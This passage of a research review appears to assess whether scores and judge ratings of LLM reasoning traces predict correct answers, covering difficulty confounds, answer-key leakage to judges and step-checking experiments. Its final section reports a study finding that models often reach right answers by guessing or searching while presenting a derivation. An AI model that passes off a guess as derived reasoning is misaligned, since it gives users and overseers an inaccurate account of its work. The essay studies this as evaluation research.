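$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G-B}{N} + 1\right).$$

Here is a trace for the notebook problem, with labels assigned by hand:

| Sentence | Label | Value in $V$ |
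|---|---|---|
| Six notebooks cost £4 each, except that every third one is half price. | Data | 1 |
| That makes two at half price, so the total is four full prices and two halves. | Warrant | 1 |
| Let me check that I have read the offer correctly. | Monitoring | 0 |
| It might possibly mean something else. | Qualifier | 0 |
| The total is £20. | Claim | 1 |

Three of the five sentences get full marks, so $V = 0.6$. One of the four transitions is bad, and if the others are neutral, $C = \frac{1}{2}(-\frac{1}{4}+1) = 0.375$. The score is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.375$, or about 0.53.

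Now delete the two hesitant sentences. $V$ rises to 1, and one of the two remaining transitions is good, so $C = 0.75$ and the score is about 0.93. (One of Kim and Yang's case studies counts the step from data to warrant as good too. On that reading the scores are 0.57 before the deletion and 1.00 after it.)

Both versions have the same answer and the same reasons for it. If the model was unsure about the offer, the edited trace scores much higher but is a less faithful record. The formula doesn't measure truth either. The trace with the misread offer and the answer of £18 has much the same structure as the sound one, so it would probably get a similar score.

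### Doubt in Toulmin's model and in the score

According to Hitchcock and Verheij, Toulmin's book emphasized that reasoning includes attacks on a view as well as support for it, and that conclusions can be qualified. In his model, the rebuttal represents the first point and the qualifier the second, yet each scores zero on state validity when it appears alone. *ODYSSEY* (Mahadevan, 2026), a framework for building AI models whose claims people can inspect, starts from the same theory but requires an argument to have both a qualifier and a rebuttal to be complete. All seven arguments in its first test were complete, but the system still held every one for review because completeness shows only that an argument is ready to inspect.

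One of Kim and Yang's own case studies shows a drawback of the penalty. GPT-oss-20B had to diagnose a 22-year-old man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and reported receiving messages from aliens through his television. It correctly chose schizophreniform disorder, and its trace scored 0.42. In two of the sentences that scored zero, the model ruled out other diagnoses. It rejected brief reactive psychosis in one because the question mentioned no stressor, and schizophrenia in the other because six weeks is too short.

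Kim and Yang write that the answer appears to come from recalled knowledge rather than systematic deduction. This seems harsh, because the trace gives the duration of schizophreniform symptoms, compares it with the six weeks in the question and eliminates two alternatives, as a diagnosis should. A human rater asked about sufficiency would probably credit it for the sentences that lowered its score.

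Hesitation could still be a bad sign in practice. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared traces for the same question and found that most of their ten models were right less often when they spent a larger share of the trace reviewing earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy. Kim and Yang's penalty for hesitation may therefore work as a statistical rule for many models, and they chose the details of their score partly by statistics.

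### The correlation and how the score was tuned

Kim and Yang scored the argument structure of 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks. For each of the 273 model-benchmark pairs, they calculated the model's accuracy and the average score of its traces. The correlation between the two was 0.741. Simpler measures of the text correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.147 for length, −0.207 for variety of vocabulary and 0.221 for perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Within each model, the correlation between argument score and accuracy over the 39 benchmarks was between 0.78 and 0.91.

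The score had an advantage over those simpler measures because Kim and Yang tuned it on the same benchmarks. They tried different sets of good and bad transitions and kept the set whose scores correlated best with benchmark accuracy, among those consistent with Toulmin's and Flavell's theories. They had many possible sets to choose from, since eight labels give 64 ordered pairs and each pair can be good, bad or neutral. They also chose the 0.7 weight because it came close to the best results on two of their tests.

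Tuning of this kind inflates a correlation, though it probably doesn't explain most of this one. Transitions make up only 30% of the score, and the correlation stayed statistically significant at every weight Kim and Yang tried. Choosing the transitions on half of the benchmarks and testing them on the other half would show how much of the 0.741 correlation remains.

The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.683 to 0.791, is also too narrow. It treats the 273 points as independent, but they come from seven models answering the same 39 benchmarks.

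### Averages and single answers

A bigger problem is that every point in the correlation is an average. Suppose a score depends only on question difficulty. Every trace scores 0.70 on an easy benchmark, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 0.55 on a hard one, where it is right 30% of the time. Average score and accuracy are then perfectly correlated, but two answers to the same question always get the same score, so the score can't help choose between them.

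The general point follows from splitting up the covariance. Let $S$ be a trace's score, let $Y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Q$ be the question. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y \mid Q)] + \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid Q],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Q]).$$

The first term is positive if right answers to a question tend to score higher than wrong answers to the same question. The second is positive if questions that models usually get right have higher average scores. Someone choosing among several answers to a question needs the first term, but benchmark averages give information only about the second.

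The correlations within each model control for model identity, as Kim and Yang say. But each model's 39 points differ only in their benchmarks, so these correlations are the most exposed to the effect of difficulty. A model that writes "wait" and "maybe" more often on hard questions would produce them even if its hesitant answers were no worse than its confident answers to the same question. Feng and colleagues warn about this problem and dealt with it by collecting 16 traces per question from each model and subtracting the question's average from every measurement. Kim and Yang's totals work out at one trace per question for each model, so they can't make this comparison.

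Machine translation researchers constantly test automatic scores against human judgment, so they have known for years that a score can be more reliable for comparing systems than for judging individual segments of text. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference version. When systems were compared on averages over whole test sets, BLEU correlated with human judgments at above 0.9 for translation into English. For individual segments, the correlation was below 0.5.

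*Ties Matter* (2023) lists three ways to correlate scores for individual translations: pool them all, compare translations of the same passage, or compare translations by the same system. Kim and Yang's main result resembles pooling, and their results for each model resemble comparing translations by the same system, although both use averages. A within-question comparison would correspond to comparing translations of the same passage.

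*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, which can be used to detect scores that reflect only the difficulty of the input. One of them scores translations from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so a sound method of testing metrics should rank it low. A similar sentinel for reasoning traces would predict accuracy from the question alone. If it also reached a correlation of 0.74 with benchmark accuracy, the labels would have added nothing to that result.

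A score that tracks difficulty can still be useful. If a model's average TRACE score drops on a new set of questions with no answer key, its accuracy has probably dropped too.

### Seven models on the same benchmark

Comparing different models on the same benchmark removes much of the effect of difficulty. Kim and Yang's published averages allow this, and the results are much less consistent. The intervals in this table use the same method as theirs, with seven points instead of 273:

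| Benchmark group | Accuracy of the seven models | Correlation with average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32–92% | 0.32 | −0.57 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95–99% | −0.05 | −0.77 to 0.73 |
| ARC (school science) | 81–98% | −0.16 | −0.81 to 0.67 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 73–94% | 0.71 | −0.09 to 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | 70–84% | 0.53 | −0.37 to 0.92 |
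| GPQA (graduate science) | 37–77% | 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 38–62% | 0.29 | −0.59 to 0.86 |

Seven data points are too few to establish very much. Six of the seven intervals include zero, and most are also consistent with a strong correlation. Even the 0.92 correlation on GPQA depends heavily on one weak model, Qwen Turbo, which had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest score. Without it, the correlation is 0.74 and the interval includes zero. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found the same problem in machine translation, where a single outlying system could completely change the conclusion about a metric.

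On GSM8K all the models were nearly perfect, so there was hardly any difference in accuracy to predict. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% of the questions right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%, yet their average argument structure scores were 0.581 and 0.582. On the 2025 questions alone, Claude had the higher structure score, 0.573 against 0.556, although it got 27% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. Kim and Yang point to a pair of models that fits their view better. GPT-oss-120B had both a higher structure score and higher accuracy than the smaller GPT-oss-20B in every benchmark group. These two models come from the same family and probably write in a similar style, whereas differences in style between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude could easily hide a difference in the quality of their reasoning.

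### Right and wrong traces

Kim and Yang also compared individual traces. They sorted the benchmarks into six subject areas and found that traces with right answers had higher average scores than traces with wrong answers in all six. The gap was largest in the natural sciences, at 0.071, and smallest in business, economics and law, at 0.038. In mathematics and logic it was 0.057.

Difficulty also contributes to these gaps. In the hypothetical example above, where the score depends only on difficulty, correct traces average 0.66 and incorrect ones 0.57 if the two benchmarks are the same size. That 0.09 gap is larger than any Kim and Yang found.

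The published averages show roughly how much this matters in mathematics and logic. If every trace had the average score for its model and benchmark, correct traces would still score about 0.026 higher than wrong ones, because the averages tend to be higher where accuracy is higher. That is nearly half of the reported gap. The other 0.031 must come from differences between traces by the same model on the same benchmark, so the score contains some information beyond the benchmark average. Part of that 0.031 may again reflect difficulty, since some questions in a benchmark are harder than others.

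Gaps of this size would only weakly separate correct traces from incorrect ones. If scores in both groups followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a randomly chosen correct trace would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 66% of the time with a gap of 0.057, and 59% of the time with a gap of 0.031.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that the scores can mispredict correctness. A high-scoring trace can lead to a wrong answer because it starts from a false or outdated fact, misinterprets the question, contains an arithmetic mistake or picks the wrong option after correct reasoning. A model can also answer correctly with a low-scoring trace because it guessed, matched keywords, recalled the answer or kept expressing doubt about a correct initial idea.

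One example of a high-scoring error is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a chemistry question about whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. Claude worked out the first part correctly from standard electrode potentials. For the second, it reasoned that acids supply more protons and that protons speed up the reaction, but the reaction is often slower in acid. It then rechecked the first part, repeated its mistake about the second and confirmed the wrong answer. The trace scored 0.86 despite the false premise.

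### Agreement with a judge

Kim and Yang also used the score to choose between two answers to the same prompt, which holds difficulty fixed. DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, and GPT-4.1 picked the better answer. The answer with the higher TRACE score won 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing, which is no better than chance. Kim and Yang say the results are modest because the score doesn't measure factual accuracy and the classifier works poorly on code and stories.

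The judge's choice is also only a stand-in for correctness, and picking the shorter response predicts that choice almost as well as the TRACE score does. Kim and Yang report that picking the longer response agreed with the judge 37% of the time in mathematics and 44% in coding, so picking the shorter one would have agreed 63% and 56% of the time, leaving ties aside. The mathematics percentages are consistent with a set of 87 comparisons. If so, the TRACE score agreed with the judge on one more prompt than picking the shorter response did.

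## Ratings of single traces compared with right and wrong answers

Several recent studies score individual traces instead of benchmark averages and compare the scores with an answer key. Question difficulty can still distort the results unless the traces answer the same question. If the rater knew the right answer, the rating may also just reflect whether the trace reached it.

### Behavioral Lift

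The most detailed labels come from Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of text questions and three of questions about images. GPT-4o read each trace and marked nine behaviours as present or absent. For each behaviour $b$, the researchers then calculated its Behavioral Lift:

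$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{right} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{right} \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

On the text benchmarks, traces with the label "confidence calibration" were right 99.6% of the time and traces without it 20.0% of the time, a difference of 79.6 points. Traces labeled "self-correction" were right 12.4 points more often than traces without that label, and traces labeled "uncertainty acknowledgement" were right 13.9 points less often.

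A trace acknowledges uncertainty if it expresses any doubt. It is calibrated if its certainty matches the strength of its reasoning, so weak reasoning in tentative wording and strong reasoning in confident wording should both count as calibrated.

None of the nine labels is a rating of cogency, but five of them overlap with its criteria:

| Behaviour | What GPT-4o looked for | Nearest criterion | Lift, text benchmarks | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, instruct model |
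|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | Uses the appropriate facts or theory | Acceptability | +80.3 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Confidence calibration | Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | Sufficiency | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-awareness | Recognizes missing information | Sufficiency | +52.7 | +18.7 | +15.8 |
| Goal tracking | Keeps to the question and its sub-goals | Relevance | +52.5 | +40.5 | +43.4 |
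| Evidence citation | Ties claims to facts in the prompt | Relevance | +49.1 | +29.9 | +26.8 |
| Planning | Breaks the problem into steps | None | +26.3 | +12.0 | +13.8 |
| Self-correction | Revises an earlier claim | None | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | Considers alternatives | None | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgement | Expresses doubt | None | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

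The matches are rough. Calibration involves sufficiency because the judge has to decide how strong the reasons are before comparing the model's confidence with that strength. The last four behaviours describe how a model works through a problem, and any of them could appear in a good or bad argument.

The last two columns come from a test that holds difficulty fixed. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3, one trained to reason at length and one ordinary "instruct" version, generated eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems. For every problem that had traces both with and without a behaviour, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between the two groups, then averaged the differences across problems.

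Across questions, doubtful traces were right less often. When traces on the same question were compared, the difference was close to zero for the reasoning model (+0.6 points, 95% interval −2.1 to +3.4), while some of it remained for the instruct model. The reasoning model's doubt seems to have been a sign of a hard question. As suggested earlier, this may also explain why Kim and Yang's structure score, which penalizes hesitation, tracks benchmark accuracy.

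Calibration's advantage also shrank, but difficulty may not be the reason. Problems that the model got right all eight times contribute a difference of zero, and there must have been many of them, since the reasoning version was right in about 88% of its traces.

Self-correction had a larger advantage in the reasoning model when the question was the same. Feng and colleagues found that more review usually went with lower accuracy, but review is a different measure. It includes any text that checks or restates earlier work, while self-correction requires the model to change something.

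Nyandwi and colleagues mainly wanted to compare these results with the effects of reasoning training. On the mathematics benchmark, reasoning models corrected themselves in 54.6% of traces and the comparison models in 12.5%. Hypothesis testing and expressions of doubt were also much more common in reasoning models, but calibration was not. The behaviours that make a trace look careful therefore had the weakest relation to right answers.

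### A judge who knew the answer

GPT-4o received the question, the trace and the correct answer. The form it filled in required it to state whether the trace reached the correct conclusion before it assessed the nine behaviours. It had therefore already marked the conclusion right or wrong when it judged whether the model's confidence was justified.

This seems to have affected the results. About 3,150 of the text traces had wrong answers, and GPT-4o marked fewer than 20 of them (0.6%) as calibrated. Yet it also found that about 970 of the wrong traces expressed doubt. Many of those should have counted as calibrated, since the model was unsure and its reasoning was weak. In a further test of seven leading models on graduate science questions, only one of roughly 460 wrong answers was marked as calibrated.

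One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A figure skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to her right, and the question is which way she ends up facing. The model correctly finds six full turns with 90 degrees left over. It first writes west, then works out east, then writes that it is confused because "the solution says west", although the question included no solution. Nyandwi and colleagues present the trace only as an example of uncertainty acknowledgement, but a model that writes that it is confused when its reasoning is confused also seems fairly well calibrated.

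A simple calculation shows how much lift the answer key could produce by itself. Suppose that some property appears in 85% of right traces and also in 85% of wrong ones, so that it predicts nothing. Suppose too that 62% of traces are right, as in the text data, and that the judge refuses the label to every trace with a wrong answer. All the traces with the label are then right. Among those without it, the share of right answers is

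$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.15}{0.62 \times 0.15 + 0.38} \approx 0.20.$$

The useless property would have a lift of about 80 points, almost the same as calibration's, so we can't tell from the reported figure whether calibration is highly informative or useless.

A judge who needs the answer key to see the flaw in a model's reasoning can't use the label "overconfident" to predict whether an answer is right. The label may still be accurate, because wrong answers may usually come from flawed reasoning, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer would then be overconfident.

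The same objection applies to knowledge alignment, and in part to goal tracking and evidence citation, because the judge had to assess how well the model did these things. It applies less to self-correction, hypothesis testing and doubt, which are often recognizable from phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "I'm not sure". The labels that the answer key could most easily have influenced had the largest lifts. The key may have inflated those lifts, or quality may matter more than visible effort. The data fit both explanations.

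The within-question test doesn't help here because it holds difficulty fixed but doesn't hide the answer. The form also had an overall quality rating that defined "strong" partly as reaching the correct conclusion, so correlating that rating with correctness would be circular.

### Do the researchers' checks remove the problem?

Nyandwi and colleagues checked their labels in several ways.

Three other language models labelled 600 of the mathematics traces. For calibration, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.56 to 0.81. The paper doesn't mention hiding the answer from any of them, so they may have agreed partly because they all knew it.

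The researchers checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 decisions, which makes careless labelling unlikely. But they don't report hiding the answers or GPT-4o's labels from the checkers, whose judgments may have been biased in the same direction as GPT-4o's.

Flipping up to 20% of the labels at random left the ranking of behaviours largely unchanged. An answer key would bias the labels in one direction, and this test doesn't measure the effect of that kind of bias.

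**Lucky guesses.** When GPT-4o judged a trace's answer right but its reasoning bad, it marked only 3.4% of traces as calibrated, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning. So the label depends on more than whether the answer is right. However, GPT-4o assigned all these labels in one pass, and a negative overall assessment of a trace could have affected each of them.

**Probes of hidden states.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations. Among traces with right answers, the probe scored a randomly chosen calibrated trace higher than a randomly chosen uncalibrated one 77% of the time for the reasoning model and 89% for the instruct model. This is good evidence that the label reflects something about the trace besides correctness. But the suspected bias is in how the judge treated wrong answers, and too few of those had the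 label for the researchers to run the probe on them.

The researchers also asked the reasoning version of Qwen3 to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant theory and recognize missing information. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they asked it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. On a second set of mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 62.0% with the first prompt and fell to 46.3% with the second. Neither prompt produced a statistically significant change on graduate science questions.

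Prompting is the most independent of the checks because its accuracy results don't depend on GPT-4o's labels. But it doesn't test whether ratings of traces are informative, since instructions can help a model reason without making such ratings informative. Each prompt also changed several things at once. On the first benchmark, the share of traces marked as calibrated rose by 3.4 points, less than the 5.8-point rise in accuracy, and self-awareness fell.

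None of these checks removes the objection. Relabeling a sample of the traces without the answer key would test it directly. If calibration still had a large lift, the objection would fail.

### Traces without contradictions

An automatic check that doesn't use the answer key gave a very different result. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on four benchmarks with a framework called RQEval. It measures "local logical coherence" with a small classifier that labels the second sentence in each neighbouring pair as contradicting the first, following from it or doing neither. A trace's coherence score is the share of pairs without a contradiction.

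Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, average coherence did not correlate significantly with accuracy (−0.083) or with any of the framework's other four dimensions, such as giving the same answer when asked again. Phi-2, the least accurate of the seven models, had the highest coherence overall.

With only 28 averages, the 95% interval for the correlation with accuracy runs from −0.435 to 0.291, which rules out a strong positive relation between the averages but not a weak one. The averages also reuse the same models and benchmarks, as Şenol and colleagues acknowledge, so the real uncertainty is greater.

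The study didn't hold difficulty fixed, but its published averages allow the seven models to be compared within each benchmark. The correlations are 0.05 for school arithmetic, −0.45 for academic subjects, −0.61 for common-sense questions and −0.08 for the researchers' own synthetic questions. With seven points each, none is distinguishable from zero, and there is no sign that pooling the benchmarks hid a positive relation.

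The larger limitation is that the measure only checks whether neighbouring sentences contradict each other. Şenol and colleagues give every one-sentence response a perfect score, so "The answer is 20" counts as fully coherent. The muddled notebook trace from earlier might also score well, because its false sum, its remark about buying in bulk and its discount don't plainly contradict each other. A model that notices a mistake and writes "No, that's wrong" may lose marks. The result shows that a lack of such contradictions is a poor guide to a model's accuracy, but it provides little evidence about acceptability, relevance or sufficiency.

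This result and Nyandwi and colleagues' could both be accurate, because one study used a broad judgement made with the answer visible and the other used a narrow judgement made without it.

### Comparing several traces for a question

Contradictions may be more informative when they occur between separate attempts at the same question. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025) built the R2PE benchmark to test whether reasoning chains reveal wrong answers. It has about 38,300 items from eight datasets and six models. Each item contains five responses to one question and is labeled by whether the most common answer is right.

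The baseline uses only the vote. If $a$ of the $n$ responses agree, its normalized score is $2(a - n/2)/n$. The proposed method, the process discernibility score, averages this score with a measure of how well the responses support each other. For every sentence in one response, a classifier like the one in RQEval finds the sentence in another response that best supports it. The least supported sentence determines the score for the pair.

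In their example, a question asked for the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four responses said American and one said Canadian, so the vote score was 0.6 and the baseline accepted the wrong answer. But the responses named different actors. If their average support for each other was, say, −0.7, the combined score would be −0.05, and the method flags anything below zero.

Across 45 combinations of dataset and model, the method's F1 for detecting wrong answers was 5.1 points higher than the baseline's. Part of this gain could come from the choice of cut-off, because the baseline missed many wrong answers at the cut-off the researchers used. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all possible cut-offs, was about 3 points higher.

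The method doesn't use the correct answer when it scores the responses, so the text really does seem to contain information that the vote lacks. In tests on two question-answering datasets, the text comparison without the vote beat the vote in seven of ten cases, tied in two and lost in one. (The text still included each response's answer, so this isn't a pure test of the reasoning.)

Even so, R2PE doesn't show that better arguments end in right answers. The method gives higher scores to responses that agree, so five copies of the same bad argument would score very well. Good reasoning can also score low. The researchers examined 53 right answers that the method had wrongly flagged in one dataset. They attributed 7 of these errors to different but valid solutions, and 14 to correct extra information that only some of the responses included.

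The test also doesn't control for difficulty, because each question gets one combined score and the test compares different questions. This doesn't matter for a system that decides which questions to check again, but it means the result can't help choose between two traces for the same question.

### Abandoned attempts

Feng and colleagues' within-question comparison does bear on that choice. Their best predictor was the share of a trace that the model spends on attempts it later abandons. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned ones, and then calculated

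$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned attempts}}{\text{all steps}}.$$

For example, if a model spends two steps on a misreading of the notebook offer, then drops it and solves the problem in four more steps, the fraction is 2/6.

Among traces for the same question, those with lower fractions were more likely to be right. This held for all ten models on both mathematics and science questions, and was clearest on hard mathematics problems. Trace length and the share of review predicted correctness less consistently. When the researchers generated 64 traces for each problem from a recent mathematics competition and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy rose by up to 10%.

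Claude drew the graph, and the procedure, as described, did not give it the answer key. It may sometimes have worked out the answer itself. But Feng and colleagues report that it could mark every step as successful in a trace with a wrong answer, even when it correctly judged that the answer was wrong, so the label is unlikely to simply repeat correctness.

This is the best-controlled result of the group, but an abandoned attempt isn't necessarily a bad argument. A model may try an approach, correctly show that it fails and move on. A trace that goes straight from a false premise to a wrong answer, like the misread notebook trace, has a failed-step fraction of zero. The fraction measures how smoothly the search went. A rater asked about cogency might ignore the abandoned attempts and grade only the final derivation.

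### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to sufficiency in *Beg to Differ*. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked a rater to choose which option the remaining reasoning supported, or "inconclusive". A trace counted as inconsistent if the rater's choice differed from the model's answer. They applied this test to about 65,000 traces by six models, on multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts in six languages.

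Inconsistency was rare in English (0.9% to 3.1%, depending on the model) and more common in Korean (8.5% to 13.3%). The rates were higher when the answer was wrong, at 3.4% to 12.9% in English and 18% to 28% in Korean.

For Qwen2.5-72B in English, these rates imply that answers were right about 90% of the time when the rater found that the reasoning supported them and about 58% of the time when it did not. The difference is sizeable, but checking for support catches few mistakes, because 88% of the model's wrong answers had reasoning that supported them. The misread notebook trace would also pass, since its reasoning does lead to £18.

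The raters saw the question and the options but not the model's final answer, which is an advantage over Nyandwi and colleagues' design. However, the traces came from different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap between 90% and 58%.

The rater for the full set, the language model Llama-4-Scout, was also weak. In 24 cases where two human annotators agreed, it chose the same option as they did in only 15. In one published example, a trace rejects option A because Africa doesn't have the lowest economic growth, and then argues for option D. The rater labelled the trace as supporting A. Errors like this could account for many of the inconsistencies in English, where the rates are only a few per cent.

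The human annotators also judged whether the reasoning was coherent and whether it contained enough information to answer the question. Kappa was 0.39 for coherence and 0.53 for sufficient information, higher than most figures for debate posts. But there were only 72 annotations, and Ovalle and colleagues based their large-scale results on the choice of option instead.

### Traces as lessons for a weaker model

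A good argument should help its reader reach the conclusion. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, used this idea to evaluate 99,528 traces from 12 reasoning models on mathematics, graduate science and word puzzles. They gave a weaker "student" model longer and longer opening portions of each trace and had it finish the problem each time. They measured a trace's usefulness by the student's average accuracy across these portions.

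More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.47. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 82%, but ranked eleventh of 12 on usefulness. The least accurate model, a small Llama variant at 49%, ranked first.

Differences in problem difficulty could explain this result more simply than the idea that good reasoners explain themselves badly. Roytburg and colleagues scored only traces with right answers, so each model's score came from the problems it had solved. A weak model mostly solves easy problems, and the student will do better on those whatever the trace contains. Ranking the models only on problems they all solved would remove this advantage.

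The researchers did use such a set, of 902 problems, in another test that compared usefulness with the scores of two reward models, which learn from people's preferences to predict which of two responses people would choose. Among these right answers, the correlation for individual traces was −0.04. So traces that reward models score higher aren't more helpful to a weak reader, at least when the answer is right.

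No judge rated the traces for usefulness, so the usual problem of a rater who knows the answer doesn't arise. The student wasn't told the correct answer, although a long enough portion of a correct trace may reveal it. The study left out wrong traces, so it can't show whether useful traces are more often correct.

### Blind ratings of cogency

The missing study would have raters score several traces for the same question on acceptability, relevance and sufficiency without seeing the answer key, and would then compare their scores with correctness. A brief literature search found no such study from 2026, though some recent work includes parts of this design.

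In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five people rated the relevance of the text that models write before their answers. They saw the question and that text, but not the final answer, whether it was correct, or which model wrote it. The raters agreed very closely on relevance, with an alpha of 0.919 on 402 texts, far above any figure for debate posts. Their ratings served to check an automatic relevance score, and they didn't rate acceptability or sufficiency.

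*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) also withheld information about correctness from six volunteers who read traces for mathematics problems. They judged only whether the model clearly changed its approach, but the same set-up would work for rating quality.

Raters who can't see the answer key can still solve the problem themselves, and the design should allow this. A rater who redoes the notebook sum and finds a mistake is using information that would also be available when nobody knows the answer. The design only has to keep raters from being more certain than they could be in practice.

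*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) suggests how well a careful rater could do. Its final labels for 237 physics traces record whether the answer was right and where the first genuine error occurred. 130 traces had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error. If every wrong answer came from an error in its trace, traces without errors were always right and traces with errors were right 22% of the time. This 78-point difference is about as large as the lift of calibration.

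Those labels don't show that raters can find the errors without knowing whether the answer is right, because the annotators judged the answer as well as the steps. A physicist who has decided that an answer is wrong has reason to keep looking for a mistake. Even so, annotators agreed less about errors than about answers. The final labels were based on two sets, one of them by physicists, which agreed on whether the answer was right 95.6% of the time but on whether the trace contained an error only 79.3% of the time. When both sets marked an error, they placed it at the same step about half the time.

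## Experiments that check or corrupt the steps

People who judge the steps of a trace can disagree about what counts as an error, as the physicists did. Researchers who generate their own problems know which steps a correct solution needs, so they can write a program to check each one. They can also corrupt traces and see what a model learns from them.

These experiments bear on whether a valid trace predicts a correct answer and whether training a model on valid traces improves its answers. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a valid trace might predict a correct answer even if the model would have learned just as much from nonsense traces.

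### School problems with a step checker

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, which generates artificial school mathematics problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and the question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones.

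The checker tests whether the trace uses only quantities it has already defined, calculates each one from the inputs specified in the problem, does the arithmetic correctly, and ends with the requested quantity. It separately compares the final answer with the true value.

The researchers trained a small model from scratch on valid traces only, for problems that take up to 15 operations. They then tested it on problems with up to 23, using 4,096 problems at each level. The last two columns here come from their published counts:

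| Operations | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace | Right when the trace was valid | Right when the trace was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

Within the training range, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of right answers did not. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems get longer.

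Someone who has a trace but no answer key needs to make the reverse inference, from the trace's validity to the answer's correctness, and that held up well. Even on the hardest problems, answers with valid traces were right 62 percentage points more often than answers with invalid ones. The paper states that the correlation between validity and correctness drops on longer problems, but its counts give correlations of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.62 for the three rows, which do not decline steadily. The main change is that invalid traces rose from 1% of all traces to 58%.

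By definition, a valid trace can't end in a wrong answer. The 93.7% is possible because the checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. In nearly all the traces it marked valid that had wrong answers at 15 and 20 operations, the model used the right numbers but multiplied the wrong pairs.

Invalid traces led to right answers so often partly because errors cancel easily in this kind of arithmetic. Around 15% of the problems have the answer 0, and multiplying by zero cancels any earlier mistake. In 119 of the 750 invalid traces that reached right answers on the hardest problems, the model multiplied a wrong value by zero. In another 234, the wrong input or result happened to have the right value. Another 352 didn't parse, including one where the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had defined as lowercase u, which a human rater might forgive. The 31.6% could well be lower for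 ordinary word problems.

Just over half of the 750 invalid traces used defined symbols and correct arithmetic, and their errors could be found only by comparing the traces with the problem. A rater who redid the arithmetic without rereading the question would have passed them, just as they would have passed the misread notebook trace.

### Checks on traces in ordinary language

Most traces don't follow a fixed format, so a program can't check them directly. In *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from the problem, earlier steps and plausible background assumptions. On ProofWriter, a set of small logic puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were right 94% of the time when the trace passed and 61% when it failed.

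The gap was much smaller on the other two tasks, with 84% against 80% on biomedical questions and 87% against 79% on tax law. Only 25% and 15% of traces passed on these tasks, respectively, so most failing traces still had right answers. A trace with good reasoning can fail because the model couldn't translate a sentence or find a supporting premise. The two percentages in each pair also come from different sets of questions.

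Results for single steps are similar. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge checked every step in 1,000 mathematics solutions by one small model. The judge marked 18% of the steps as wrong in solutions with right answers and 50% in solutions with wrong answers. Finding one bad step therefore wasn't enough to conclude that the answer was wrong.

### Right answers by the wrong method

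Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions in which a model guessed or searched for the answer instead of deriving it. They audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers relied on such a shortcut.

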